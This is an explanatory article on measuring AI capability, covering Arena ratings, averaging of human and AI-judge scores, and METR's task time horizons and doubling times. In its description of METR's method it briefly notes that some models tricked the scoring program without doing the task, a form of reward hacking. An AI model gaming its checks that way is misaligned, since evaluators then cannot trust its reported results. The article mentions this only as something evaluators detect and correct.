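Chiang and colleagues found that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters, so a clear lead on Arena is some evidence of better answers. But Arena's ranking can differ a lot from other tests' rankings. GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier and slightly leads the Epoch Capabilities Index, but it is not among the top 15 models on Arena's November text leaderboard. Claude Fable 5.2 is one point behind Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the leaderboard nine months earlier. The Decoder reports that the researcher Andrej Karpathy became suspicious when a Gemini model that had disappointed him ranked far ahead of everything else, while Claude 3.5, which he found among the best for daily use, ranked much lower.

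One likely reason is that everyday prompts are often too easy to separate strong models. Suppose models A and B answer 80% of prompts equally well, so voters choose between them at random, and A wins every vote on the other 20%. A then wins 60% of all votes and leads by 70 points. It can't extend this lead by getting better at the hard prompts, since it already wins every vote on them.

Votes also show how consistently people prefer one model, but not how strongly. If A's answers are always slightly tidier than B's, A might win 95% of the votes and lead by 511 points. If C gives much better answers than B on one prompt in ten and slightly worse ones on the rest, C might lose 90% of the votes and trail B by 382 points, even if it is far more useful overall. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the strengths as utilities, with the probability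 of choosing an option proportional to its utility. In that sense, people choose a model with twice the utility of another twice as often, but it may not be twice as useful to them.

Ratings on Arena have risen substantially without a gain in user satisfaction. Chen and colleagues estimate that an average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of 220 points. Yet the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% at the start of that period and 20.6% at the end. Users judged the newer answers to be better, but they also expected more.

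Lewis argues that ratings work well for games because being good at a game is almost the same as being likely to win it. Chess players differ in calculation, intuition and knowledge of openings, but what counts is who beats whom. Unlike games, most work has no opponent. If one model beats another in 99.9% of programming contests, its odds of winning are about 1,000 to 1, but it isn't necessarily 1,000 times better at programming. Both might write working software, with the winner always finishing a second sooner.

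Lewis thinks the odds don't capture everything even in chess. The best engines would never lose to a human, so their odds against humans could be thousands or millions to one, or unlimited. He doubts that they are that many times better at chess. They do find moves that no human would, but a high-level game is usually lost through a clear mistake, which engines don't make. Avoiding mistakes is a large part of chess skill, but it determines the odds almost entirely.

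When two such engines play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw. If the better one wins 2 games out of 100 and draws the rest, it scores 51%, a lead of 7 Elo points. Organisers therefore start the games from positions where one side already has an advantage. If the better engine then wins 30 games, draws 60 and loses 10, it scores 60% and leads by 70 points. Lewis asks whether such tournaments reveal another part of chess skill or are no longer really chess, since neither engine would have reached those positions by itself.

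## May ratings by people and by AI judges be averaged?

Ratings by people and by AI judges may be averaged, but the average can put two systems in the wrong order because the steps on a rating scale may not be equal in size. A **Likert item** is a statement, such as "the answer was helpful", that people rate by how much they agree with it, usually in five steps from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A **Likert scale**, in the strict sense, adds up several items about the same thing, so ten five-step items give a total between 10 and 50. Many developers now use an **AI judge** instead of human raters. This is a language model that takes a question, an answer and some criteria as input and outputs a number, often from 1 to 10.

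Suppose people rate the answers of a customer support chatbot. An answer gets a 2 if it contains a serious mistake, a 3 if it is correct but incomplete, a 4 if it is correct and complete, and a 5 if it is also well written. An average treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, even though the first may decide whether the customer's problem gets solved and the second only improves the prose.

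### When relabelling reverses the order

Here are the ratings of two imaginary systems.

| Rating | System A | System B | A: this rating or higher | B: this rating or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 90% | 100% |
| 3 | 10% | 20% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 70% | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 15% | 50% | 15% |

A has a higher mean than B, 3.90 to 3.85. If we change the top rating's label from 5 to 4.5, the order of the five ratings stays the same, but B leads by 3.78 to 3.65.

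The last two columns explain the reversal. If S is the share of answers with rating k or higher, and g is the size of the step up to k, then

$$\text{mean}=1+g_2S_2+g_3S_3+g_4S_4+g_5S_5$$

B has a larger share of ratings than A at or above 2, 3 and 4, but a smaller share at 5. If the first three steps on the scale are equal, A has the higher mean only when the step from 4 to 5 is more than six sevenths the size of each of the others. Few people who set up a rating scale could say whether the last step is that large.

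If one system's share is at least as high as the other's at every cut-off, and higher at one or more, it has **first-order stochastic dominance**. No increasing relabelling can then reverse the order of the means, because every step is positive. For example, A dominates a system C that gets the five ratings 10, 10, 20, 30 and 30% of the time. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) notes that the order of two means is stable under every increasing relabelling only if there is dominance. Checking for dominance on a five-point scale takes four comparisons.

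Researchers who study generated text have seldom checked whether ratings may be averaged. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites a 2019 review by Amidei and colleagues, in which 31 of 38 papers that used Likert scales treated them as interval scales, and only one gave a reason.

### The dispute over means

Jamieson (2004), in *Likert Scales*, complained that medical education researchers routinely ignored their own statistics textbooks. She pointed to two recent papers that reported means and standard deviations of Likert ratings without arguing that the intervals were equal. She preferred medians, modes and rank tests because, as an earlier critic had put it, the average of "fair" and "good" is not "fair-and-a-half". She also passed on a useful test, which is that anyone who claims to have an interval scale should be able to say what units a score of 3 is measured in.

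The medians she proposes are too coarse to distinguish some systems. If ten systems each get a 5 on most of their answers, all ten have a median of 5.

Norman (2010), in *Likert scales, levels of measurement and the "laws" of statistics*, replied that parametric tests such as the t-test are robust, meaning that they give about the right rate of false alarms even when the data break their assumptions. He cited research going back to the 1930s. A later simulation, *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales*, supports him. It found that using rating scales instead of continuous variables only modestly reduced these tests' statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference), and suggested samples about 25% larger.

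Norman's point is sound, but it concerns only the labels. With 10,000 ratings each of systems A and B, a t-test would find A's lead of 0.05 significant, at about three standard errors. But the test can't show whether the step from 4 to 5 should count as a full point, however many ratings we collect.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, criticised the practice on other grounds. They searched three psychology journals for articles mentioning "Likert" and found that every article that analysed ordinal data had treated the numbers as metric, meaning equally spaced. (*Ordinal Models* puts the count at 68 articles.) They then demonstrated that this can lead to false alarms, missed differences and reversals. Following the demonstration requires understanding the model they recommend instead.

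### The ordered-probit model

In an **ordered-probit model**, every answer has a place on a continuous scale of quality that nobody observes. Thresholds divide this scale into bands, and the rater reports the band. If a system's answers have a normal distribution of quality with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the chance of rating k is

$$P(\text{rating}=k)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_k-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k-1}-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

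where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and τ are the thresholds. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) give an example with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1, and thresholds of −1 and 1 around the second rating. The chance of a 2 is then 0.84 − 0.16, or 68%. A computer estimates the thresholds from the ratings, so they need not be evenly spaced.

All three errors can occur even with evenly spaced thresholds. We can see this by comparing a steady system with three erratic ones, using thresholds of 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5.

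| System | Mean quality | Standard deviation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 4.5 | 1 | 4.32 |
| Erratic 1 | 4.5 | 2 | 3.97 |
| Erratic 2 | 5.0 | 2 | 4.23 |
| Erratic 3 | 5.2 | 2 | 4.32 |

Erratic 1 is as good as the steady system on average but gets a lower average rating. Erratic 2 is better than the steady system and still gets a lower average rating. Erratic 3 is better by a larger margin, but the average ratings don't show the difference. The rating scale's ceiling causes these errors, because an erratic system's failures pull its average down while its best answers can't get more than a 5.

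Liddell and Kruschke found that averaging several Likert items does not solve the problem, although defenders of averaging often say that the objection applies to single items and not to summed scales. If ten items all have the same ceiling, each gives the erratic system too low a score, and so does their average. Averaging reduces random error but not this bias, so it makes the wrong answer look more certain.

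These demonstrations show that the errors are possible, not that they are common. If two systems have the same spread of quality and raters use the same thresholds for both, the better system dominates and comes out ahead on every average. Large differences in spread are most worrying near the top or bottom of a scale.

The ordered-probit model usually assumes that all raters share the same thresholds and that quality is a single quantity with a normal distribution. The second assumption matters more than it seems to, because Lord's objection to test scores applies here too. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* points out that stretching the hidden scale and its thresholds together changes no predicted rating. If we replace every quality x with 1 − e^(−x), the steady system has a mean of 0.98 and Erratic 2 has a mean of 0.95, which reverses the order of their means but not of their medians.

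With ratings alone, the model therefore can't measure how much better one system is than another. It still improves on plain averages, because it separates a system's typical quality from its spread and can fit ratings that cluster at the top of the scale.

### How many ratings does a comparison need?

In *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, Howcroft and Rieser (2021) compared how often an ordinal model and a linear model, which treats ratings as equally spaced, would detect a real difference between two text generators. They fitted ordered-probit models to several sets of human ratings and used the results to simulate experiments with 3 or 10 ratings per text and 50, 100 or 500 texts per system. The true difference between systems ranged from a quarter of the average distance between thresholds to the full distance. They simulated 100 experiments for every combination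 of these settings and analysed each with both models, which allowed for harsh raters and difficult texts.

The ordinal model was always more likely than the linear model to detect the difference, and it did about as well with 50 texts as the linear model with 100. Its advantage was largest when the ratings were noisy and the difference was small. Howcroft and Rieser concluded that most human evaluations in the field were too small to detect typical differences between systems.

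The comparison somewhat favours the ordinal model, because an ordered-probit model also generated the data, and real raters may not behave like one. But Howcroft and Rieser took the thresholds and noise from real ratings, so the simulation is a reasonable guide for planning a similar study.

### The numbers that AI judges favour

Researchers can test an AI judge's scale directly by asking it to rate the same answers on a different range. If the scores were an interval measure of quality, a new range would change only the unit and the zero, and converting all the scores to a scale of 0 to 100 would remove the difference. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini answer six benchmarks and then score its own answers on 13 ranges.

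After conversion, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from the score on the 0-to-5 range, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Some of this difference may be random, because an AI judge can score the same answer differently on different runs. But the averages also differed between the two ranges. On ArenaHard, whose prompts have no single right answer, the same answers averaged 97.4 on the 0-to-5 range and 93.3 on the 0-to-100 range.

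The judge has favourite numbers, and it doesn't always adjust them to the range.

| Range | Most common score | Share of all scores | Converted to 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 5.0 | 78.9% | 100 |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 4.6 | 32.9% | 90 |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 7.0 | 58.5% | 80 |

Nobody would choose the last two ranges in practice, but they suggest that the judge treats 7.0 as a natural top mark even when 7.2 is available. Telling the judge to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer helped most where answers are clearly right or wrong. For the range from 6.2 to 7.2, this instruction cut the share of large differences from 65% to 3% on a set of mathematics problems, but only from 97% to 72% on ArenaHard.

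Scores also often bunch near the top on ordinary ranges. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that AI judges often gave preferred answers more than 8 out of 10 and rejected answers only slightly less, and that many pairs tied. A judge that gives most answers the top mark is like a saturated benchmark, and its average mainly reflects how often it found a fault.

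### Harsh judges and new versions

Two judges can agree about which answers are better and still give very different scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 AI models grade 2,377 student essays. On the 977 essays written for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average. Yet all the judges' scores had similar correlations with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change its correlation with human marks, so correlation can't reveal this kind of disagreement.

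A constant shift cancels out if one judge scores every system, but it matters when the judge changes. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions or generations and found a shift in every pair, of up to 133 points. Someone who switched judges between two school years could have reported a steep but false decline in writing. Marking a few dozen essays by hand and correcting the new judge to match them removed almost all of this decline.

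Averaging repeated scores from the same judge made the scores more stable but no more accurate. Adding up sub-scores can also help less than expected. When a judge marked several aspects of an essay in one reply, the marks partly reflected a single overall impression of the essay. Asking about each aspect separately halved this effect.

One way to allow for harshness is to extend item response theory to judges. In the many-facet Rasch model, as *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, the chance of each score depends on the AI model's ability θ, the item's difficulty δ, the judge's severity α and a set of thresholds τ, which need not be evenly spaced:

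$$\log\frac{P(\text{score}=k)}{P(\text{score}=k-1)}=\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_k$$

This gives each judge a single severity for all answers, which is sometimes too simple. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on several hundred machine-learning research proposals. The new Gemma was harsher than the old one in part of the quality range and more lenient in another, so no single correction could fit both parts.

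Zhang and Yang distinguish a shift in the scale's zero point, a change in the order of the proposals and a loss of resolution. The new version of Qwen mainly gave higher scores, by about a third of a standard deviation, which one can correct. But the new version of Mistral-Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals selected as the top 30% changed. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal and it could still list defects, but its scores no longer distinguished most of the proposals, and no correction can recover an order from identical scores. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation.

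### Score probabilities and pairwise comparison

A language model acting as a judge assigns a probability to each possible score, but most users see only the score it prints. Suppose it gives one answer an 8 with 60% probability and a 9 with 40%, and another answer an 8 with 60% and a 7 with 40%. The most likely score is 8 for both answers, but their probability-weighted averages are 8.4 and 7.6.

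Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared an AI judge's average score with its most likely score on pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. The average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers separately from 1 to 9 without first explaining its reasoning, using the average raised its accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark from 84% to 88%. Much of the gain came from the 17% of pairs in which the most likely scores tied, where the average was right 72% of the time.

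A probability-weighted average treats the nine scores as equally spaced, which looks like the mistake Jamieson complained of. Wang and colleagues also tried a method that uses only the order of the scores. It takes the probability that the first answer would get the higher score and subtracts the probability that the second would, so relabelling the scores without changing their order can't affect the result. With GPT-4o, this method was 87.8% accurate, compared with 88.0% for the average. This suggests that nearly all the improvement came from using the probabilities and little from assuming equal spacing.

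A developer can also avoid the question of spacing by showing the judge both answers and asking which is better, as Arena does with human voters. GPT-4o reached 90.5% this way on RewardBench. Smaller judges often did better when they scored each answer separately. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained to evaluate text, reached 82% with separate scores and 75% with direct comparison on another set of answers. All the judges in this experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and Wang and colleagues thought that comparing two answers required a stronger model, so today's small judges may no longer have this difficulty. Direct comparison also loses some information, because a judge that only picks winners can't report that both answers were bad.

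## What does a task time horizon measure, and how is its doubling time found?

An AI model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. Unlike Elo ratings and the ECI, time horizons form a ratio scale, because they are measured in minutes and hours.

### From a stopwatch to a horizon

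METR starts with a suite of tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest take more than 20 hours. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.

METR then pays professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. Each task typically got about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians who reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR leaves out the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If two successful attempts took 1 hour and 4 hours, the task length is 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average would be 2.5 hours. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no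 usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded.

Next, each AI model attempts every task, usually six or eight times. METR's staff look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program without doing the task, and correct those scores. They fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. Some tasks belong to families of up to 20 similar ones, so METR weights each task by 1 divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

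This is close to item response theory, with the logarithm of the horizon as the model's ability and the logarithm of the time humans take on a task as that task's difficulty. But METR measures difficulty by timing people on the tasks, while the ECI estimates it from the AI models' scores.

### Human time and AI time

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the AI spends on it. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Short tasks also do not add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could do them in parallel.

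The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to the task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

A model succeeds half the time, on average, on tasks at its time horizon, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks that take humans equally long. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the uncertainty is about which tasks of a given length a model can do.

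### The odds on a task of any length

Call the model's 50% horizon h, the task's human time t and the slope of the curve β. METR's formula for the chance of success is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

The log-odds of success are therefore β ln(h/t), and taking the exponential gives the odds:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{\beta}$$

Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

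$$t_p=h\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At 50% the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% it equals 1/4, and the horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/β).

If all models share the same slope, β, doubling a model's horizon multiplies its odds of success by 2^β on every task. METR tried a shared slope in a 2026 analysis, and its results for Claude Opus 4.6 imply that β is about 0.84. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

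| Human time | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance with a 2-hour horizon | 85% | 76% | 64% | 50% | 36% | 24% |
| Chance with a 4-hour horizon | 91% | 85% | 76% | 64% | 50% | 36% |

A model's chance of success falls slowly as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon fails about one in seven 15-minute tasks, but it completes nearly a quarter of 8-hour tasks. So it isn't safe to delegate every task shorter than a model's horizon.

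### Why 50% and 80% horizons can disagree

METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each model. The ratio between the horizons of models A and B then depends on the success rate:

$$\frac{t_p(A)}{t_p(B)}=\frac{h_A}{h_B}\left(\frac{1}{p}-1\right)^{1/\beta_A-1/\beta_B}$$

For example, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, gives METR's original figures for two OpenAI models. The slopes in the last column can be calculated from the two horizons.

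| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope β |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 25 min | 0.81 |
| o3 | 92 min | 20 min | 0.91 |
| Ratio of GPT-5 to o3 | 1.49 | 1.25 | |

GPT-5's horizon is 49% longer than o3's at one success rate and 25% longer at the other. If we extend the two curves, they cross at a success rate of about 96%, and o3 has the longer horizon above that.

The extended curves are unreliable, though. METR says, in a note by one of the original paper's main authors, that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths. Those tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If faults made 2% of them impossible, no model could reach 99% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

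"A's horizon is twice B's" is nevertheless a meaningful statement, as long as one names the success rate and the set of tasks. (Whether each doubling is an equal gain in capability is another matter.)

The same two numbers, h and β, determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not measured independently of the 50% horizon. METR took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was about 12 hours, changed all its failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, and fitted the curve again. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours, but the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, even though this hypothetical model did better on some tasks and worse on none.

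This happens because the logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks. When a strong model fails a few of them, the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve is steeper (the published horizons imply a slope of roughly 0.9 instead of 0.6) and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

A shared slope reduces this distortion and makes the ratio between two models' horizons the same at every success rate. METR tested 50% horizons from shared and separate slopes by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The shared slope predicted best of all the curves METR tried. Nguyen and Fithian also found that it beat separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of accuracy. Some of the difference between 1.49 and 1.25 in the GPT-5 example may therefore be noise in the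 two slopes. With a shared slope, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours instead of 12.

### How long do the tasks really take?

The human times are least certain for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. METR reported in January 2026 that it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and that the other 26 were estimates.

Timed attempts and estimates both give imprecise task lengths. METR calculated that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the tasks listed as longest are there partly because their times were overestimated. The longest tasks are therefore probably shorter than METR's figures, which would make the best models' 50% horizons too long.

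METR estimated this effect by adding extra noise to the task lengths, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to data without noise. With the standard method, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. With a shared slope, it fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes. The closeness of the two results is somewhat reassuring, but METR warns against trusting these numbers much. Its range for the reduction in the best models' horizons is 0 to 60%.

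Some of the figures also depend on conventions. METR uses geometric means, and ordinary averages would raise the average times by about 25%. METR also ignores failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, though giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes that person longer than six hours. Top engineers would be faster than the people METR hired, so using their times would shorten every task length and every horizon.

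### A small set of tasks

METR considers the choice of tasks an even larger source of uncertainty. About 15% of the suite is public, and METR recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all the drop came from RE-Bench, a group of five machine-learning tasks. On four of them, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in at most half its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply very good at this type of work.

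The ratio between two models' horizons can also change when the models themselves have not. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and o3's rose from 94 to 121 minutes. This raised the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to o3's from 1.5 to 1.8.

METR estimates the uncertainty from the choice of tasks by bootstrapping. It draws task families, tasks and attempts at random from its own data, fits the curve to the sample, and repeats this many times. Time Horizon 1.1 gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, with a 95% interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

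The intervals widen because the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours. If a model succeeds on most of the long tasks, the data don't show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve. METR warned on its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because both models attempt the same tasks and an unusually easy selection raises both estimates.

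Horizons can differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. For some collections of tasks, a horizon may not exist. Nguyen and Fithian's definition requires the chance of success to fall steadily as human time increases, because otherwise the curve might cross 50% several times or never. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between success and a task's price, although price should be a decent guide to the hours involved. The METR author who reports this says he still doesn't know why.

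### Fitting the doubling time

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line:

$$\log_2 h=a+b\times\text{date}$$

The slope b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1/b. METR doesn't use release dates when it estimates the horizons, so the method doesn't guarantee that the points will lie near a line.

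Two points are too few to fit such a line. In Time Horizon 1.1, the original GPT-4 of March 2023 has a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 of November 2025 has a horizon of 320 minutes. That is 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. Starting instead from the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which has almost the same horizon (3.6 minutes), gives a doubling time of 116 days. Two models released close together give an even less reliable estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Claude Opus 4.5 with a horizon more than twice as long, but their confidence intervals overlap so much that the true ratio could be far smaller or larger.

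In March 2025, METR first reported a doubling time of about seven months for models released from 2019 onwards. A figure of about four months became common after Time Horizon 1.1, but it covers only models released since 2023, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
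| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the upper right figure uses their old horizons. Starting in 2023 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165, and the new version shortens it from 165 to 131. So about half of the apparent change from seven months to four comes from the choice of starting date. Progress may have been faster in the later period, but the doubling time for the whole period did not change.

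The new tasks had this effect because they lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% while raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the old and new task sets measure slightly different trends. The 95% interval for the new figure, 107 to 161 days, also overlaps widely with the interval for the old figure, 129 to 211 days.

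METR published another update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The Newsroom America article wrongly attributes the four-month doubling time to METR's original plot, which showed seven months.

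### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

Later that month, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

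These findings are compatible because an error that multiplies every human time by the same number c also multiplies every horizon by c. On the logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope:

$$\log_2(ch)=\log_2 c+\log_2 h$$

If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR estimates, a two-hour horizon becomes 4.6 hours, but the doubling time stays the same.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, stronger engineers may have attempted the harder tasks, a possibility that ErnestScribbler mentions and that the public data can't test. Suppose METR's times are right for 4-minute tasks, but its 4-hour tasks would take ordinary engineers 8 hours. Progress from a 4-minute to a 4-hour horizon is a 60-fold increase, or 5.9 doublings. After the correction, it would be a 120-fold increase, or 6.9 doublings in the same period,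 so the doubling time would be about 14% shorter.

The same error matters less over a wider range of task lengths. METR points out that its tasks differ in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings, so a twofold error at the long end would change the doubling time by only about 7%. This supports the long-run trend well, but it is a weaker defence of the faster growth since 2023 or 2024, which covers fewer doublings and depends more on long tasks whose lengths were estimated, not timed. METR's Tom Cunningham has made this point about 2025, when a systematic error in those estimates could have made progress seem to accelerate more, or less, than it did.

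## Does each doubling of the time horizon mean the same gain in capability?

Each doubling of the time horizon probably does not mean the same gain in capability, although METR's published doublings are close to equal steps in one technical sense. A doubling always means twice the human time. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) says that AI is "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, which would be true only if capability were proportional to the horizon. The weaker claim that every doubling is an equal gain is true only if tasks get harder by the same amount each time they double in length.

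### A curve instead of a straight line

METR's formula assumes exactly this. If all AI models share a slope β, the log-odds that AI model j will succeed on a task of human time t are

$$\alpha_j-\beta\log_2 t$$

where α is the AI model's ability. Each doubling of t lowers the log-odds by β, whether the task grows from 2 seconds to 4 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks. Their first version of the formula replaces log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. The curve may never fall, but it can be steep in some places and flat in others. All the AI models share it, so it shows how a task's difficulty for AI rises with human time. METR had already tried splines without success, but it had fitted a separate one for each AI model.

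The second version is a full item response model, in which every task has its own difficulty. The curve gives the average difficulty of tasks of a given length, and a particular task or family of tasks can be harder or easier than average. This version also allows for repeated attempts at a task having similar results. If attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts by one AI model at one task would be all successes or all failures. In fact 83% are, so eight attempts at one task give much less information than single attempts at eight tasks.

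A flexible curve can always fit the data it was fitted to at least as well as a straight line can, so Nguyen and Fithian compared the versions on tasks left out of the fit. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group after fitting each version to the other four. They scored the predictions in four ways. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, so a forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the AI model succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The log score penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The other two scores test the 50% and 80% horizons directly by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones.

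With three ways of weighting the task families, this made 12 comparisons, and both new versions beat the straight line in all of them. Much of the improvement came from AI models of the GPT-4 era, which had horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual AI models, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance, and for the strongest ones, the three versions are nearly the same.

The fitted curve is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. On average, 30-minute tasks in METR's suite are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

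### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests for any scale that expresses ability in an outside unit such as human time. The first, **predictiveness**, is whether human time predicts AI success. The second, **comparability**, is whether equal multiples of human time mean equal changes in difficulty.

A hypothetical case shows how doublings of the time horizon could represent different gains in capability. Suppose that, above 30 minutes, making a task ten times as long cuts the odds of success to about a seventh, as METR's shared slope implies. Suppose also that going from 3 to 30 minutes lowers the log-odds by only a tenth as much.

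| | 3-minute tasks | 30-minute tasks | 5-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (horizon 3 minutes) | 50% | 45% | 11% |
| Model B (horizon 30 minutes) | 55% | 50% | 13% |
| Model C (horizon 5 hours) | 89% | 87% | 50% |

B's horizon is ten times A's, but B is only slightly more likely to succeed on tasks of any length. Task length predicts success poorly in this range, because each model is about as likely to succeed on a task that takes a person 30 minutes as on one that takes 3. C's horizon is ten times B's, and C is far better than B at everything. The scale therefore fails on comparability too, since the same tenfold increase in horizon can mean a small or a large gain in capability.

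To check predictiveness in the real data, Nguyen and Fithian compare their curve with a line on which human time would explain half the variation in difficulty. Human time predicts difficulty well over the whole suite but poorly between 2 and 30 minutes, so comparability fails in that range. They also plot each AI model's chance of success on tasks of seven fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, and the results for 4 minutes and 15 minutes are close together.

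These two tests are narrow. Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real software work, that one number for ability and one for difficulty are enough, and that human time is measured well and means the same thing on every task.

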